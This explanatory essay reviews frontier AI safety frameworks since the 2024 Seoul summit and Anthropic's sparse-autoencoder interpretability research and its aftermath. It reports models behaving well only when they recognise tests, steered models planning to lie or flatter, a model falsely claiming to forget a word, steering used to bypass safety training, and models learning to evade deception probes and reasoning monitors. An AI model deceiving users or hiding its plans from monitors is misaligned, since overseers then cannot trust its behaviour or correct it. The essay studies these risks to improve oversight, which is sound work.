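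Clinton was more confident, at 85 percent, that within 6 to 18 months language models would be able to work through most open-source code and find security holes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). He was right about the direction, but his timeline was slightly too early if the test is success on that scale.

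### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework days before the summit. Mowshowitz said in *AI #65* that he had heard it was unambitious but would reserve judgment. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 18 June, he wrote that any framework was far better than none, because outsiders could then criticize it and the company could improve it. But he agreed with Stein-Perlman, who had called this one weak and unambitious in the title of his review.

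The framework listed "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind would test its models regularly, prepare when a model came near one of these levels, and stop development if a model reached one before the protections were ready. Stein-Perlman had noticed that the document did not contain the word "commit".

The tests were further apart than those of its competitors. Google DeepMind aimed to test each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every doubling. If a new model used 256 times the effective compute of the last one, OpenAI would have to test it eight times, Anthropic four times and Google DeepMind three. Longer gaps are safe only if capabilities grow smoothly, and Mowshowitz did not think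 anyone should rely on that. (He also doubted that OpenAI would really stop to test eight times.)

Mowshowitz also thought the levels were too high. At the lowest autonomy level, a model could already acquire money or other resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented machines. He called that "a five alarm fire". Under OpenAI's framework, a similar ability was a reason to stop training. Google DeepMind described several grades of protection but had not decided which grade went with which danger.

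The framework did not cover persuasion or misalignment. Omitting persuasion was odd, because Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. A reader replied that persuasion deserved less attention than cyberattacks or automated research, which were more likely to lead to extreme harm. The framework dealt only with people misusing a model, and left for later the problem of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

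Google DeepMind has since filled both gaps. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records that the February 2025 version covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. A later update added manipulation. Mowshowitz's third complaint was that none of the three companies had a plan for finding dangers that were not already on its list. Almost no company has such a plan today.

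Mowshowitz was kinder than Stein-Perlman about OpenAI's written framework, which he thought would be pretty good if the company followed its spirit. He objected to the company's conduct, writing that "a safety framework you do not adhere to is worth nothing." OpenAI had held back GPT-4o's scorecard and broken a public promise of computing power for its long-term safety team.

### Who kept the promise

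Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported. They brought the total to 20 companies. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The number was still twelve at the end of the year. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that did not do what the pledge required.

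Sources disagree on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a safety framework. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the framework as published. That table relied partly on companies' own answers. In its 2026 index, the institute found no published framework, which agrees with METR.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. They did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded some of the same companies' frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's index.

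| Company | Score, 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | no framework | D− |
| Mistral AI | no framework | F |

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 18 and 8 percent. G42 came third, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. The standard was deliberately high, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting what others already do.

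All twelve scored between 0 and 10 percent on looking for unknown kinds of risk, the gap Mowshowitz had pointed out in 2024. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that hasn't defined this can decide later where its threshold for "severe" harm lies, so its Seoul promise to stop at that threshold loses most of its force.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the limits in the draft, without the report on test results that it had promised. In August it published the final framework with the thresholds removed.

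### Weaker promises and new laws

According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. In *AI #65*, Mowshowitz had quoted the earlier pledge as one of the company's five main commitments.

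In the framework it published just before the Paris deadline, Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

There is a reasonable argument for such conditions. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, which builds the dangerous model anyway. Mowshowitz accepted a version of this argument in June 2024, when he saw "no real point" in one laboratory adopting very strict security while others with similar models had none. But if every company waits for the rest, nobody has to stop first. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, do it at the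 same time and can verify it. The Seoul text lets companies change their methods, but it makes no exception for what competitors do. A company that will build an intolerably risky model because someone else might is no longer keeping the promise it signed.

In the week of the summit, OpenAI published an update on its safety practices, saying that an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. Mowshowitz responded with a line of laughter. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule that group.

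Legislators have made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it.

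That partly answers Stein-Perlman's worry, since officials now have a reason to read these documents. But Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation in California. A breach of a vague promise is hard to prove, so a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, a Frontier Compliance Framework, which the same researchers judged less comprehensive than its existing voluntary policy.

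## Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude

Mowshowitz had also put off covering an Anthropic paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It came out on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, and changed its behaviour by turning single concepts up or down. Mowshowitz covered the paper in a separate post on 27 May.

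### How to find a concept inside a model

A language model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can picture a list of D numbers as an arrow in a space with D dimensions. "Scaling Monosemanticity" starts from the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction in that space, called a feature. The further the arrow reaches in the Golden Gate Bridge direction, the more strongly the model is representing the bridge.

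A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to each other, and a large model represents far more concepts than that. But the number of directions that can fit almost at right angles grows extremely fast with D. Features then overlap slightly and can interfere with each other. The interference stays small because only a few concepts matter at any moment. For example, a sentence about a bridge rarely involves tax law. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

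A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to find these directions. Its first layer, the encoder, takes the activations x and works out how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i. The encoder multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, aᵢ. ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose the weighted sum for the bridge feature is 7 for a sentence about the bridge and 1 for a recipe, and the constant is −2. The feature's activity is then 5 for the sentence and 0 for the recipe.

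The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature has a direction, dᵢ. The decoder multiplies every direction by that feature's activity and adds them all up, along with a constant b, to get x̂, its copy of x. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of samples:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

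The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ. The penalty favors using only a few features at a time. Without it, the network could use every feature a little for every text, and none of them would have to mean anything. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the network could reduce it by combining tiny activities with very long directions. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They, or other models, label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

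Mowshowitz worked through the equations and understood them well enough, but in his summary he refers loosely to "neuron clusters" and the distances between them. A feature is a direction, not a group of neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many features. The paper measures how close two features are by the angle between their directions. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features just duplicated single neurons. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

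### What the features did

The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Many features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. These were 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

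Even that set of features was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They thought finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training Sonnet had taken.

To check whether four of the features matched their supposed concepts, Anthropic's researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages for each. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. The feature also responded to descriptions in other languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. At weaker levels it responded to other bridges and monuments, so its name is less accurate for weaker activity.

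The researchers then used steering, which means forcing a feature to a chosen strength while the model runs, to test whether features affect behaviour. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in code, and on other mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised its strength on correct code, Sonnet made up an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output as if the fault were not there. With the feature still forced down and a small change to the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended on the exact prompt.

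Other features concerned deception, power-seeking and flattery, which Mowshowitz disliked in GPT-4o. When the researchers set a secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, Sonnet planned in its notes to lie to the user. With a flattery feature at the same strength, it lavished praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. Raising a feature for inner conflict, or one for honesty, made it admit it still knew the word.

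Mowshowitz thought features related to deception had to exist, since a model could hardly predict human writing without a concept of deception. Their presence does not mean that Sonnet was secretly dishonest. "Scaling Monosemanticity" makes a similar point, and adds that it does not show any of the features to be useful for safety.

### A day with the Golden Gate Bridge

In the paper, the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, and Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge. Later that week Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would recommend spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked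 it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was Golden Gate, for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

Anthropic described steering as a "precise, surgical change", unlike prompting Claude to play a bridge or training it further on bridge texts. The change was precise in where it acted but less so in its effects. One user, who complained that the model misread questions, wanted a slider to reduce the bridge's influence. The researchers found that a model steered at around a hundred times a feature's normal maximum usually produces nonsense.

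Mowshowitz loved the idea of the slider. He wanted sliders for brevity and humour, and one for flattery that could be set to negative. He also imagined game characters built from features, and a program that reads a question and picks the best settings for it. But he saw that anyone with access to a model's internals could also use steering to get around its safety training. In the paper's example, turning up a feature for scam emails got Sonnet to write one.

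For many of these uses, simply asking the model turned out to be easier. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford found that a plain instruction in the prompt steered two of Google's small open models better than every other method they tested, and that sparse autoencoders did poorly. Users can simply ask for brevity or humour, Mowshowitz's first examples, though a slider might still work better than a prompt when a model ignores instructions or the user wants very fine control.

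### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, was less impressed by the paper. On 5 May, more than two weeks before it came out, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. In *EIS XIII*, posted the day the paper came out, he reported that every prediction he had given a probability above 50 percent had come true and none of the others had.

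Casper also had a rule for scoring the paper. The paper gained 1 − p points if it did something he had given probability p, and lost p points if it did not.

| Prediction | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A first demonstration on some useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
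| Fine-tuning through the features that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Blocking abilities that never appeared in the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that did appear in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing one that did not | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting unusual inputs by how badly the autoencoder copies them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
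| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The score is the number of predictions that came true minus the number his probabilities implied, which is 3 − 3.74, or −0.74. The three things the paper did added 0.26 points, and the seven it did not do subtracted 1.00. If the ten outcomes were independent, a gap of about one in either direction would be ordinary luck, so the paper did only a little less than he had expected.

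Casper called the experiments brilliant, but objected mainly that Anthropic kept showing off selected examples when it should have been testing whether its tools beat the alternatives at practical tasks. When a reader asked whether steering counted as such a test, Casper answered that Anthropic had not fixed a list of edits in advance or compared its results with other ways of changing a model.

The paper does make one small comparison, covering seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each case, the researchers built a rival direction from a handful of examples. The rival directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. The researchers warned that the rival method might do as well or better with more examples, so the comparison does not settle Casper's point.

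Casper had also begun to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained as "safety washing", or research sold as safety for publicity, than as practical safety work. He partly blamed this publicity for a statement to the House of Lords in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, blamed the firm, which he thought was lying. Mowshowitz agreed, and was confident that Anthropic's safety team was sincere. But he thought Anthropic's overall presentation made such misreadings easier, and that the company should be more careful.

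Mowshowitz had also worried that the examples were cherry-picked. One of the paper's authors assured him that they were not, and he took some comfort from the 3,000 randomly chosen features that Anthropic had published, 1,000 from each dictionary. This sample is good evidence against the suspicion that most features are meaningless, but it does not show how often steering works, because the researchers chose which features to use in the steering experiments.

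Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard, because Casper was asking whether the technique beat its competitors when Anthropic had asked whether it worked at all on a large model. Mowshowitz expected most of the missing results within a year. Nanda thought much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering. He said Sonnet was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer and found some of the features impressively abstract, but he considered this "a difference in degree not kind".

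### Comparisons and audits since 2024

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from August 2024 describes tests of how interpretable features are. But an interpretable feature can still be unsuited to a particular task.

In March 2025, Nanda's own team published the kind of comparison Casper had asked for, testing ways to detect a user's harmful intentions from a model's activations. A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new kinds of prompts. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Within a year of Mowshowitz's May 2024 roundups, simpler methods were ahead on both steering and detection, and Casper's scepticism looked justified. *The Story So Far*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex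 Ten, describes the field in 2024 and 2025 as "back to feeling confused and miserable".

However, a probe finds only what somebody trained it to find. Mowshowitz had argued that the great advantage of Anthropic's approach was that it could find things nobody was looking for, and the later results are better in that respect.

In the same month as Nanda's results, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features in different layers of a model affect each other. The 2024 paper had found hints of such effects in the middle layer. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California all contributed to the answer, Sacramento. Researchers used the 2025 method to trace such chains through the whole of a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that the model chose rhymes before it wrote the line. The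 method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic also set up a competition in which teams had to find a hidden aim it had trained into a model. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only talk to the model failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data.

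By September 2025 Anthropic was using features to examine models before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a model that often noticed when it was being tested and then behaved unusually well. Features linked to artificial situations were active during a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Even its worst results were better than those of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that the model really was safer. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz agreed that it probably was, but he was less confident that the problem was under control.

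This audit was a practical use of interpretability on a model that millions of people were about to have, which is much closer to what Casper wanted than Golden Gate Claude. The researchers did have a hint to start from, because the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the audit as one influence on his team's decision to judge its methods by how well they do on testable safety problems in current models, which is very similar to what Casper had been asking for.

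Anthropic has continued this practice. In 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had so far changed the model's behaviour only modestly. A model that can make this distinction could behave well only when it is being tested, so developers have a strong reason to examine its internal representations and then train on what they find.

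### Training against the readings

In May 2024, Mowshowitz warned mainly about that last step. Sonnet's training had not rewarded it for looking harmless to someone reading its features, so the features were a fairly accurate record. If developers began to reward models for clean readings, a model might learn to be harmless, or it might learn to represent harmful plans in a form the tool does not recognize, and the readings would look equally good either way. Anthropic's autoencoders also covered only one layer, so they could miss a lot.

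He thought some uses of features avoided this risk. Someone who wants a humour slider benefits from a clear humour feature, so that kind of use should favour models that are easier to read. When developers use the readings to control the model, the pressure is towards models that are harder to read.

In 2025 Mowshowitz made the warning into a rule, calling training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". The best evidence for the rule comes from a related practice, monitoring models' written reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher described work by Bowen Baker suggesting that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning makes the monitor less reliable. The idea has spread well beyond Mowshowitz's readers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum,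 an industry body, advises companies, other things being equal, not to train this reasoning to "look nice".

The evidence on activations is more mixed. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a 2026 review of the research, argues against a complete ban. The usual training methods score whole answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely, without calculating how to change the activations to fool a probe. A model can still learn to write in ways the probe misses, for example by presenting a cheat as good engineering. But in experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, a large enough penalty for setting off the probe, combined with a strong pull towards the model's original behaviour, produced honest answers in all four models they studied.

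Gupta and Jenner got a worse result when they rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe did not detect. About 30 percent of the evasion remained when the original and retrained models processed the same text, so the activations themselves had changed. In their setup, though, an honest answer could not earn a high reward. The review's explanation is that models evade probes mainly when honest answers are hard for them to find or are not rewarded.

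Taufeeque and colleagues also found a problem that a ban would not prevent. After they trained a model on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, with no probe involved, general deception detectors' scores on it fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model had apparently come to represent cheating as honest. A new detector trained on those tasks still worked perfectly, so developers may have to keep rebuilding their detectors even if they never train models against them.

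Some companies now want to do what Mowshowitz warned about. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes in *Intentional Design* to use interpretability to guide training. Its researchers have used probes as a reward to discourage made-up facts. The resulting model was 58 percent less likely to make things up when it ran together with the probes, and the probes still worked after training. The researchers had applied them to an untouched copy of the original model, so that changes in the new model's activations could not affect the probes' readings.

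The review's rule is narrower than Mowshowitz's. Developers may train on some internal measures as long as they keep other, unrelated ones out of training to check the result. That is sensible, but developers have to know which measures are unrelated, and two probes can miss the same thing. The rule also doesn't clearly cover measures that developers monitor during training but don't train on directly. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features for deception and cheating to monitor transcripts during training, according to notes on its system card in *Section 4b*. Monitoring alone doesn't affect what the model learns, but if a developer changes the training whenever a bad feature appears and stops when it disappears, the readings help determine which model the developer keeps. A model that hides the feature then passes as easily as one that has lost it.
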